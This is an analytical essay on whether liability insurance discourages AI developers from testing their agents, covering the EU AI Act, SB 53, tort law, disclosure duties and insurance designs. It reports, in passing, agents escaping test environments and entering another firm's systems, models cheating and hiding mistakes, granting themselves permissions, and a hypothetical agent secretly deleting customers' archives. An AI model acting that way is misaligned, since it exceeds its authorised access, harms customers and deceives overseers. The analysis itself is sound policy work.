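The EU AI Act goes furthest in requiring tests and records. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. A frontier developer selling in the EU must by law do this and keep a record of it. But the duty concerns large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, so a developer could comply in full without ever checking whether its coding agent deletes a customer's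 archive. The UK has no comparable statute for frontier models.

SB 53 relies on publication. Schwarcz and Wolff, who support that approach, note that a fine cannot exceed $1 million, even if an incident causes over 50 deaths or losses above $1 billion. A developer must run any test it promised in its published safety framework, but the law requires little testing if the framework promised little. The law does avoid penalising some investigation. Certain kinds of deception by a model count as reportable incidents, but not if the developer provoked the deception in an evaluation designed to do so.

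Federal policy has moved away from compulsory disclosure of tests. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. The 308-word White House accord did not replace that requirement and is not compulsory. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the task force did not specify the consequences, and that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough. The demand covers incidents but not evaluations that a company never ran.

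Tort law, under which people sue for harm, may give firms more reason to test. In *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they had a duty to test their products. If courts apply the same standard to AI agents, a developer could not defend itself by saying that it had never looked for the danger.

AI firms may not have reason to avoid tests or records, depending on which liability rule applies. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas interviews the law professor Anat Lior, who divides opinion into three camps. Some lawyers would treat AI as a product and ask whether it was defective, while others would apply negligence and ask whether the company took reasonable care. Lior prefers strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm regardless of fault, as the owner of an escaped tiger would.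 Ignorance is no defence under strict liability. It could help most under negligence, because the claimant has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer with no test results can more easily say that it wasn't.

Even a firm duty of care would put limited pressure on an insured developer, because liability insurance covers negligence. That pressure would come mainly from any losses the developer bears itself, or from an insurer that asks about testing before setting terms.

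The premise is therefore false for frontier developers in the EU when the danger is large-scale, but mostly true for small developers and for ordinary commercial harms such as deleted files.

### How much insurance matters to the largest developers

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how large an AI firm's liabilities can be. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that the company paid $300 million in 2025 and still recorded $1.2 billion as owed in June 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover the settlement, which leaves open whether insurers paid part of it. The IPO filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without an upper limit, so Anthropic's liabilities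 could far exceed any insurance policy's limit.

OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks is also small. The company was considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on roughly $60 billion of investors' money, about 200 times as much, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

The insurance industry could not close the gap quickly. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. They worry more about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* looks at the most cover any company has bought in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that no company's total exceeds $20 billion.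 Anthropic warns in its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to insure the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Anthropic can pay large costs itself. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Suppose it bought $500 million of cover for $25 million a year (an invented figure), and a bad evaluation tripled the price. The extra $50 million a year would equal less than seven hours of revenue. Losing the policy would expose Anthropic to up to $500 million in further losses, or about 0.4 per cent of its money on hand.

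A company of this size would be foolish to give up useful information about its product to protect such a policy. But companies also buy insurance for reasons not included in this calculation. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the major developers partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has looked at the risk and is willing to take some of it. Losing one shortly before a share sale could be embarrassing, whatever the policy's price.

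Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance is the other exception, because it protects executives' own money. Sellers reports that this cover is getting more expensive for Anthropic. An executive who took David Sacks's comment about D&O cover seriously might therefore discourage internal safety reports, even if the company would benefit from them. The company's wealth would only partly remove that worry, since D&O insurance matters most when the company can't or won't pay on the executive's behalf.

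### Why small developers are different

A start-up with a few million pounds can't pay a large claim itself. It also needs insurance to make sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. If a bad evaluation led the insurer to withdraw cover, the start-up might lose its customers before anyone had suffered a loss.

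A start-up may care less about whether its insurer would pay. If a £50 million claim would bankrupt it anyway, the founders lose the company whether the insurer pays £5 million or nothing. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. It needs a certificate of insurance to show customers, and a policy that the insurer could later avoid provides one just as well. A start-up therefore has more reason than a large company to stay ignorant and to conceal what it knows. An insurer can counter this by insisting on a test before issuing the policy. Trout, the AIUC researcher who wrote the paper, expects insurers to be much better at correcting the behaviour of small AI firms than that of the giants.

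A start-up that hopes to sell itself to a larger company may also face a gap in its insurance. After a merger, a "tail" policy usually covers claims about what the start-up did before the sale, and a new policy covers what happens afterwards. "Straddle" claims, which involve conduct before and after the sale, can fall outside both policies, according to Help Net Security's interview with David Halbreich. Suppose an agent began deleting archives in May, the company was sold in June, and the deletions continued until August. An evaluation that found the fault in April would let the founders repair it or arrange cover that clearly included it, but they might still prefer not to know about it until the buyer had paid.

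### The cost of not knowing

Developers have to measure what a model does in order to build it. Engineers run evaluations to see whether a new version is better than the last one, and buyers use the results to compare products. These tests also produce some evidence of dangerous behaviour, for example when an agent in a coding test deletes the files it was meant to repair. A firm that wanted to avoid all such evidence would have to give up tests it needs for development and sales. It could more easily drop an evaluation designed only to detect hidden deletions, since few customers would ask for it.

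Developers also have to consider how an unexpected danger could harm them. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models could improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to incidents, regulatory action and damage to its reputation. It also warns that an incident involving any frontier AI could bring a backlash against the whole industry. That shared harm reduces each firm's benefit from testing, because competitors suffer part of the harm from its accidents and its own testing doesn't protect it from the backlash to theirs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares this shared danger to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

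Once an AI firm has published the results of a test, it is harder to drop that test unnoticed. If last year's system card included a test for destructive behaviour and this year's leaves it out, a customer or a journalist can ask why. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, and reported that its models had got around restrictions and given themselves permissions, even though it needed the goodwill of investors and insurers at the time. This counts against a broad claim that fear of disclosure keeps AI firms from looking for problems, though no published document can show which tests a firm decided not to run.

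Staff may also object. The Los Angeles Times reports that three researchers said in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". A month earlier an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* notes that a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. People willing to say such things in public might well reveal that the finance department had cancelled an evaluation. But if the OpenAI researchers' account is right, it suggests that people can lose their jobs for speaking out. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it wouldn't obviously protect an engineer who complained about deleted archives.

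Outside testers may find problems that a company would not have looked for. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, who come from other organisations and work inside the developer, and thezvi reads the filing as confirming that it will go ahead with them. Whether they find such problems would depend largely on whether they can choose their own questions.

The pressure to release models quickly is the strongest alternative to the insurance explanation, and a much more likely reason for a frontier developer to skip a test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models "is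 measured in weeks". If a two-week evaluation delayed a release and cost Anthropic 2 per cent of its revenue during those weeks, it would lose about $51 million, roughly as much as the hypothetical rise in its annual premium.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents that developers disclosed during 2026 help show how much an AI firm still has to tell its insurer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July. In September, the trade publication Insurance Business reported that OpenAI had admitted its models had learned to cheat and to hide their mistakes (*OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, and its IPO filing later that month made more examples of misbehaviour public. CBS News covered the filing for a general audience in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

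English law presumes that insurers know what is common knowledge in the fields they cover. An insurer that sells AI liability policies would therefore struggle to argue in December 2026 that it didn't know AI agents could break out of a test environment, enter other people's systems or misreport what they had done. A developer probably doesn't need to mention this general danger unless the insurer asks.

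The presumption doesn't extend to unpublished facts about a particular company's agent, just as it didn't extend to the fires in Cometsambre's own scrap. After one of these incidents, a developer should therefore expect to tell its insurer:

- whether the version it sells to customers behaves in the same way, and how often
- what it changed, and what evidence it has that the change worked
- any similar incidents or near misses that it has not published
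- which customers or outsiders may have suffered a loss and not yet made a claim

A small firm that builds its product on one of these models can rely on the presumption for what the newspapers reported about the model, but not for what its own engineers saw when they connected the model to customers' files.

The incidents also make it riskier to avoid a test. Once a company has disclosed that its agent entered another firm's systems, its executives have a specific reason to suspect that the next version might do the same. If they then cancel the evaluation that would have checked, an insurer has a much better argument for blind-eye knowledge than it would have had before the incidents.

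Higher premiums after the incidents would reward testing only if insurers gave credit for repairs. Suppose the incidents lead insurers to put the chance of dangerous behaviour in the earlier example at 50 per cent instead of 20. The premium for an untested agent rises from £2.8 million to £5.5 million. If the insurer credits both clean results and repairs, a developer that tests pays £3.1 million on average, so testing saves £2.4 million instead of £900,000. If the insurer credits only clean results, a developer that tests pays £5.6 million, so testing still doesn't save money.

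### What is known directly about AI firms

Public statements about AI and insurance support the argument only indirectly. Sacks described how an insurer might use an internal report but gave no example of an insurer doing so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that sceptics of insurance have found insurers encouraging customers to avoid liability by hiding information, but these examples come from other industries. The three researchers who accused OpenAI of stifling safety work blamed fear and unclear rules, and the newspaper's account doesn't mention insurance. None of these sources describes an AI firm cancelling a test, or failing to record one, to protect its insurance cover.

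It would be hard to document a case of an AI firm skipping a test because of insurance. If an executive decides against an evaluation in conversation, there is no report and perhaps no email. The firm could also have several reasons at once, for example if the test is expensive, would delay a release and might upset the insurer.

A clearer way insurance could affect records is through the lawyers cyber insurers provide. AI developers hold cyber policies like other technology companies. A developer that calls its insurer's emergency line after an AI agent misbehaves may get one of the lawyers who discourage written reports after cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff find it "easy to imagine" insurers responding to greater AI liability by bringing in lawyers and requiring symbolic safeguards. This is a prediction, but it could come true without any change in how the industry works.

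A lawyer could commission an AI evaluation before anything has gone wrong, hoping to keep the results privileged. In England, the developer would probably still have to disclose the facts it learned, but an insurer would find them harder to prove. This arrangement might also reassure a developer that would otherwise not have tested. A privileged test is much better for safety than no test, provided the results reach the engineers.

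Halbreich also advises companies to negotiate a clause under which a misstatement affects the company's cover only if certain named people knew about it. Such a clause can give a firm an incentive to keep evaluation reports from those people.

### Frontier developers, small developers and deployers

Insurance gives a frontier developer only a weak reason not to test. The company can bear most losses that an insurer would cover, it needs evaluations to build and sell its models, and the EU requires it to look for the largest dangers. Insurance may still discourage testing when an executive is worried about personal liability, or when a harm falls outside the EU duty and nobody knows how to fix it. The developer has a stronger reason to keep its written findings cautious and incomplete, because it faces lawsuits worth billions and employs many lawyers who know how an internal report sounds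 in court. Insurance adds little to that reason, since the company would write the same guarded report without an insurer.

The argument fits small developers best, because the special statutes mostly don't cover them, a withdrawn policy could stop their sales, and fewer outsiders would notice a missing evaluation. The incentive not to test should be strongest for a start-up with a silent policy, an approaching renewal and a suspected fault that it can't afford to repair, although its legal position would be weaker if a senior manager held the suspicion. The incentive should be weakest for a start-up that is applying to a specialist insurer or selling to customers who demand evaluation results. For a small firm, not recording findings is a poorer choice than not testing. In a company of 15 people the chief executive usually knows what the engineers found, so the law counts the company as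 knowing it too, and a fault is harder to repair if it is left out of the logs.

A deployer usually has a less expensive way to deal with bad test results. aicentral describes a case in which Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented for a passenger. An airline can test a chatbot on refund questions in a few days, and if the answers are bad, it can limit what the chatbot answers or take it offline. One faulty answer can reach thousands of customers, as the National Law Review points out, so the test is worth running whatever the insurer does. A deployer whose policy has an AI exclusion has no AI cover to lose by testing. One with silent cover may worry that a test report will prompt its insurer to add the exclusion. That gives it some reason to keep the report short, but it has a reason not to test only if it is unwilling to change or withdraw the product.

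## Insurance terms that reward investigation

An insurer can make testing more attractive by changing the terms it offers. It could charge more for untested agents, forgive honest mistakes in disclosure, keep covering problems that a developer finds and repairs, or pay for the evaluation. Insurers in other fields already use versions of some of these terms, and a few AI insurers say they reward testing.

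### Charging more for untested agents

Under this design, a developer either sends the insurer a recent evaluation of its agent or pays a surcharge. In the earlier example, the premium for an untested agent is £2.8 million a year. The surcharge needed to make testing worthwhile depends on whether the insurer also gives credit for clean results and repairs.

| What the insurer gives credit for | Average cost if the developer tests | Surcharge needed on an untested agent |
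|---|---|---|
| Clean results and repairs | £1.9 million | None |
| Clean results only | £2.9 million | More than £100,000 |
| Repairs only | £3.34 million | More than £540,000 |
| Neither | £4.34 million | More than £1.54 million |

The surcharge also makes it more expensive for a developer with a bad result to pretend it never tested. But competition could make the surcharge hard to maintain. Untested agents cause £2.8 million of losses on average, so a rival insurer that charges £2.8 million breaks even and attracts every developer that doesn't want to test. The surcharge would last longer if the developers most worried about their agents were the ones avoiding evaluations, because untested agents would then be riskier than average.

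A discount for clean results is easier to sustain. If the insurer already credits repairs, taking about £700,000 off the premium for a clean agent is enough to make testing pay, and the insurer still makes a large profit on that agent.

Car insurers offer drivers a similar bargain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a US study in which safer drivers tended to accept monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30 per cent safer still. An AI insurer would learn less from an evaluation than a car insurer learns from a monitoring device, because the device records everyday driving and an evaluation records only how an agent behaves in a test.

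So far, the evidence that AI insurers give such discounts is mostly predictions. Rune Kvist, who runs the AI insurer AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that systems passing an audit against his company's standard, AIUC-1, could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* predicts that organisations that can document their oversight of autonomous AI will be better placed with insurers, and that others will face exclusions or much higher premiums. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, relays a similar argument from the trade body techUK. Such predictions are weaker evidence than actual prices would be, and Kvist is selling the product he describes.

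Insurers of company acquisitions go further than a surcharge and usually exclude areas that the buyer didn't investigate. When one company buys another, the seller usually makes promises about the business, such as that it has paid its taxes. The buyer can take out a policy that pays if a promise turns out to be false. (British insurers call this warranty and indemnity insurance, and American ones representations and warranties insurance.) The underwriter normally reads the reports of the buyer's investigation before agreeing to the terms. These policies also exclude breaches that the buyer's team already knew about. A buyer that skips the tax review to save money will probably have no cover for unpaid taxes.

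The buyer can't gain cover by not investigating, but it loses cover for any problem it finds. It can accept this because it can ask the seller to lower the price, or to promise to pay if that problem causes a loss. An AI developer has no seller to bargain with. If its insurer copied both exclusions, the developer would lose cover for data deletions if it tested and found them, and also if it didn't test.

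An AI insurer would do better to copy only the exclusion for uninvestigated areas. Suppose the policy excluded data deletion until the developer had tested for it, and that deletions caused all the losses in the example. Without a test, the developer would bear those losses itself, an average of £2.8 million a year. Testing and repairing would cut its average cost to £1.9 million, even if no insurer believed that the repair worked. The exclusion would have less effect on a start-up that couldn't pay a large claim anyway, unless its customers checked what its policy covered.

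### Forgiving honest mistakes

An insurer can promise not to avoid the policy except for fraud. The developer would still have to disclose what it knew, but it would keep its cover if its summary of 10,000 transcripts left out an important one by mistake. This promise should appeal most to developers that test a lot, since they have the most results to overlook.

Many professional indemnity policies in England already promise that the insurer won't avoid the policy over a failure to disclose if the policyholder can show that it was innocent. Under the compulsory insurance for solicitors, insurers cannot avoid a policy even for fraud, though they can seek reimbursement from the people who committed or condoned it. This rule is meant to protect clients from going uncompensated because their solicitor lied on a form. Customers who lose data to an AI agent are in much the same position.

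David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer interviewed by Help Net Security, advises AI companies to make sure their insurers cannot rescind the whole policy over a misstatement in the application. He also suggests terms under which only the individuals responsible for a misstatement lose cover. Directors' and officers' policies often contain such terms, so a director who knew nothing about a false answer can stay insured even if the finance director who gave it loses cover.

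A policy that is lenient about mistakes removes one danger of testing, but it doesn't reward developers for testing. If the insurer ignores repairs when setting the price, an honest developer with a dangerous agent still faces a £10 million premium.

The design is also easy to abuse, because a developer can hide a bad result and later call the omission a mistake. In the earlier example, a developer that hid a dangerous fault had a 50 per cent chance of losing its cover, so hiding the fault cost £7.8 million on average. Repairing and disclosing it cost £5 million when the insurer credited repairs. If a fraud-only clause reduces the chance of losing cover to 20 per cent, because fraud is hard to prove, hiding the fault costs an average of £4.8 million (the £2.8 million premium plus 20 per cent of £10 million), which is less than repairing it. On these figures, the clause encourages concealment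 whenever the insurer can prove fraud in fewer than 22 per cent of cases.

The wording used for English professional firms partly solves this problem by making the policyholder prove its innocence. This would give a developer a reason to keep good records, since it could use them as proof and would struggle if it had discarded its logs shortly before renewal.

Clauses that depend on what certain named people knew need similar care. An insurer could name the head of evaluations and anyone else with the power to delay a release, because a company can't practically keep a report from the person who runs the tests.

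### Covering problems found during the policy

An insurer can also promise to keep covering a problem that the developer discovers during the policy year, reports quickly and repairs by an agreed date. Notification of circumstances already protects a developer against later claims for harm its agent has done. This promise would also cover harm that occurs during the repair and prevent the insurer from excluding the problem at renewal.

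In the archive example, the developer found on 9 November that its agent was deleting customers' files and reported it a week later. If the agent deleted another customer's archive on 12 November, before the engineers had finished turning the feature off, the insurer would pay for that loss too. Once the engineers had repaired the feature, the 2027 policy would cover it on the same terms as the rest of the product.

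An insurer's promise not to raise the premium after a bad result may not be enough, because it does not reward the developer for testing. The developer pays £2.8 million whether or not it tests, and the evaluation adds £100,000, for a total of £2.9 million. If the insurer also makes repair a condition, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of spending another £2 million, which raises the average cost of testing to £3.3 million.

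Most of the benefit goes to the insurer, whose average losses fall from £2.8 million to £1.4 million. The insurer could pay for every evaluation and repair, at an average cost of £500,000, and still be £900,000 better off. It could share that gain with the developer through a lower premium.

Insurers do have some reason to spend money this way, because reducing risk after a policy begins lowers the claims they pay. In the example, a £2 million repair prevents £7 million of losses a year, so an insurer would recover the cost if the policy had at least three and a half months left. With less time left, a rival might win the customer at renewal and benefit from the safer agent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this possibility discourages insurers from investing in their customers' safety when competition is strong.

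A developer could abuse the promise by buying the policy just before testing, much as a patient can buy life insurance before taking a genetic test. The insurer could exclude any fault that someone at the company suspected before the policy began, but it would then have to prove that someone had suspected it. It might be simpler to require one evaluation at the outset and apply the promise to whatever later tests reveal.

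Pollution insurers have taken almost the opposite approach to similar behaviour. Policies for contaminated land usually exclude pollution the owner knew about when cover began, although some restore cover once a regulator confirms that the site needs no further work. Many also exclude the cost of cleaning up pollution the owner finds through voluntary sampling, meaning soil or water tests that no law required. Without this exclusion, an owner planning to redevelop a site could keep drilling until it found pollution, then claim the clean-up cost from the insurer.

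This exclusion gives a landowner a clear reason not to investigate. But the insurer is mostly worried about paying for the clean-up, which is the equivalent of repairing an AI product. Liability policies for AI normally compensate other people and leave the developer to fix its own product. An AI insurer could therefore cover claims from problems found in voluntary tests without attracting developers that want it to pay for their repairs. If it chose to help with repairs, it could pay a share of the cost.

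The closest working model comes from a regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Audit Policy, whose current version dates from 2000, reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. A company must normally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent it from happening again. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit and meets all the other conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. If it meets every condition except the systematic audit, the EPA cuts that part by 75 per cent. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

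The policy doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm, repeated violations, or those found through monitoring that the law already required. An AI insurer could adopt most of these terms with little change. For example, it might give a developer 21 days to report a dangerous behaviour and 60 days to repair it, but withhold the promise if the same behaviour returned the following year.

Studies of the Audit Policy suggest that leniency works only under some conditions. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported, many of which concerned paperwork, were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself. An AI developer might likewise avoid investigating large faults and report small ones to look conscientious.

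*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. These facilities volunteered, so some might have improved anyway. Still, the results suggest that an insurer should combine its promise with occasional tests of its own, because a developer has more reason to report a fault that someone else may find.

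### Tests that the insurer arranges

The insurer can also commission the evaluation before cover begins. The developer gives the testers access to its agent, and the underwriter sees the report. This makes disclosure much simpler, because the developer doesn't have to tell the underwriter what the underwriter already knows. The developer must still disclose anything the test didn't cover.

If the insurer pays for the evaluation but credits only clean results, the developer's average cost with testing falls from £2.9 million to £2.8 million, the same as without it. A developer that dislikes uncertainty would still decline the evaluation. The insurer would therefore have to make it a condition of cover or give credit for repairs, which would lower the average cost to £1.8 million.

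A developer may also hesitate to apply, because if the test finds a fault and the insurer refuses cover, the developer will probably have to disclose the fault to the next insurer. The first insurer could reduce this fear by quoting its prices before the test. In the example, it might commit to a premium of £1 million if the agent passes and £3 million if the developer repairs what the test finds.

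Free tests are also risky for the insurer. If half of the developers it tests buy a policy elsewhere, it spends £200,000 on evaluations for each customer it keeps. A rival that paid nothing for the evaluation could read the same clean report and offer a lower price.

According to CSIS, Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. The agreed standard in such policies may be an error rate, which works best for mistakes that happen often enough to count. A few thousand mortgage applications are enough to estimate a 3 per cent error rate fairly precisely, but the same number of runs might never show an agent deleting an archive. Armilla's policies also cover underperformance, along with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and regulatory violations. Beazley takes a cheaper approach, making cover conditional on answers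 to structured questions about how the customer governs its AI.

AIUC has published more about its requirements than most. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says AIUC first helps a company fix the gaps in its controls. AIUC then tests the system for failures such as data leakage and unsafe tool calls (commands an agent sends to other software), and an audit follows. The AIUC-1 standard also requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice-agent company ElevenLabs obtained AI insurance along with its certificate.

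A company that repairs its product before the formal test has less reason to fear the result and is rewarded for the repair. But if the insurer sees only the final passing result, it won't learn how the product first failed or whether the same fault might come back.

AIUC describes its tests more fully in its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC says one of its assessments tries to make an agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. It also argues that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether the complete system, with its tools and permissions, is under control. An assessment like this should cover an agent deleting a customer's archive without permission, provided the testers create the conditions that trigger the deletion,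 in this case by letting the disk fill up.

AIUC also recommends relying on records of what an agent did instead of the agent's own account of its reasoning. A log of the agent's commands would show the hidden deletions, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

These are an insurer's claims about its own methods, and its advice to the Financial Stability Board may not match the terms of its policies. Three months between tests could also be too long for products that change quickly. AIUC advises reassessing a system after a material change, such as a new model, tool or permission. If a developer updated its agent every three weeks and relied on the quarterly test alone, AIUC would test only about one in four of the versions that reached customers.

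### Easy tests

Every design that rewards a clean result also rewards a developer for choosing a test its product will pass. Suppose an insurer believes that an evaluation catches 80 per cent of dangerous agents, so it charges £1.43 million for an agent that passes. The developer instead finds a test that looks equally demanding but catches only 20 per cent.

| | The test catches 80 per cent | The test catches 20 per cent |
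|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents that pass, out of every 100 agents tested | 4 | 16 |
| Developer's average cost | £2.1 million | £1.67 million |
| Insurer's average loss on an agent that passes | £1.43 million | £2.5 million |

The easier test saves the developer about £430,000 and costs the insurer more than £1 million on every agent that passes. Once the insurer notices, it may stop giving credit for any evaluation, even a good one.

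Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes several ways this could happen under AIUC's standard. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit will cover. A developer could certify its customer-service agent and leave out the one that manages archives. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be accommodating. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and effects on society.

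AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, they would bear losses on the agents they certify. This answer is good if AIUC keeps a substantial part of the risk, but weaker if other insurers carry most of it.

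CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations and develop standards for them to check companies against. Testers would then risk losing their licences if they passed dangerous products. But they would still have a reason to please developers if developers chose and paid them. The insurer could choose the tester instead, or the tester could be drawn at random from a list of licensed ones.

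Schwarcz and Wolff's more basic objection is that insurers don't know which tests or safeguards work. Insurers have learned little from cyber insurance, where even their own claims records often don't show what protection a company had in place. For AI, there is little agreement on good practice beyond broad ideas such as audits and adversarial testing. An insurer might therefore reward evaluations unrelated to the claims it later pays.

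Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. Deleted archives are harder to count, since the customer usually notices the loss eventually but may never report it publicly. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer compulsory incident reporting, which would let insurers and regulators compare safeguards with outcomes. If reports included the evaluations a company had run, insurers could learn which tests had predicted the failures.

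### Competition and confidentiality

Competition between insurers tends to favour the one that asks the least of developers. A developer about to launch a product will prefer a short questionnaire to a two-week evaluation, and so will a broker who earns a commission on the sale. In theory, the insurer with the questionnaire attracts riskier developers and eventually has to raise its prices, but it may take years of claims to discover that its customers are riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes insurers entering new markets with small policies and modest investigation, then waiting to see what claims arrive. Some deliberately charge too little to gather data faster.

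Another deterrent the same study mentions is that courts have sometimes held insurers liable after they undertook to make a customer safer. An insurer that commissioned an evaluation and missed a dangerous behaviour might face a claim from the people the agent harmed, whereas one that only asked questions would be less exposed.

A developer may also fear that showing a report to its insurer will help people who sue it. US courts often treat voluntary disclosure to an outsider as giving up privilege, and whether an insurer counts as an outsider can depend on the court and the circumstances. The risk is greatest before cover begins, when the insurer has not yet agreed to defend the developer and the two are negotiating against each other. The risk is generally lower under English law, because a company can show a privileged document to somebody in confidence without losing the privilege against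 everyone else.

An evaluation that engineers run in the ordinary course of business was probably never privileged, so sharing it waives no privilege. But sharing creates another copy, which a claimant could demand from the insurer or the certifier. A developer can limit what a claimant could obtain this way by sending the test conditions, results and repairs, but not its lawyers' opinion about its liability. AIUC says that systems for sharing information about incidents and near misses would need safeguards for confidentiality and legal privilege. A contract with an insurer can't fully provide these safeguards, because a court can order the insurer to produce what it holds.

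### A specialised or mutual insurer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout responds to many of these objections by proposing a specialised insurer for the largest AI developers. His employer, AIUC, could benefit if governments required developers to buy insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

His main example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and uses the results to set part of each plant's premium. It also has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, so a plant's operator can't escape a bad inspection by switching to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

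Trout would require the few developers at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more, and would bar them from using captives. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He thinks the market would probably fail to supply cover above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't.

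A mutual has some advantages in judging tests. Developers employ most of the people who understand evaluations, and Trout suggests that they could lend engineers to the mutual. Its members would also share the savings from a repair, because a mutual returns its surplus to policyholders instead of outside investors. But the members would be competitors, and Anthropic might hesitate to let an engineer on loan from OpenAI examine its worst test results. The mutual would therefore need permanent staff and strict rules about who could see what.

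In reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout accepts that pricing each company's risk will be difficult. He points out that insurers have other tools, such as refusing cover unless a customer adopts a particular safeguard, as many cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. He also argues that crude premiums are still useful, because a company whose premium depends on how widely it deploys its product has a reason to deploy more cautiously. Such a premium may reduce harm, but it gives the company no reason to test, because the price would be the same whatever the tests showed.

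Trout also recognises that a monopoly insurer covering the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do, so a demanding new evaluation could make every company that hadn't run it look careless. Trout recommends strict liability partly for this reason. The insurer would then have to pay for the harm whatever the industry's standards were, and could save money only by preventing it.

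Some staff at the largest developers have at least taken part in designing such arrangements. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the co-authors of AIUC's 2026 report. In that report, Trout and colleagues argue that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, and suggest a mutual as one way to handle catastrophes. The researchers' involvement doesn't commit their employers to joining a mutual.

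Trout's proposal would do little for the developer with the coding agent. It targets catastrophes at a handful of very large companies, whereas insurance gives developers the strongest reason not to test when they are small and the harms are ordinary commercial ones. Insurers also give small customers less individual attention. Trout's industry contacts told him that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of that attention. For a small developer, a cheap standard test is more realistic than a visiting team of engineers. The insurer could choose the tester, exclude data deletion until the agent had passed, and restore the cover once the developer had repaired any fault.
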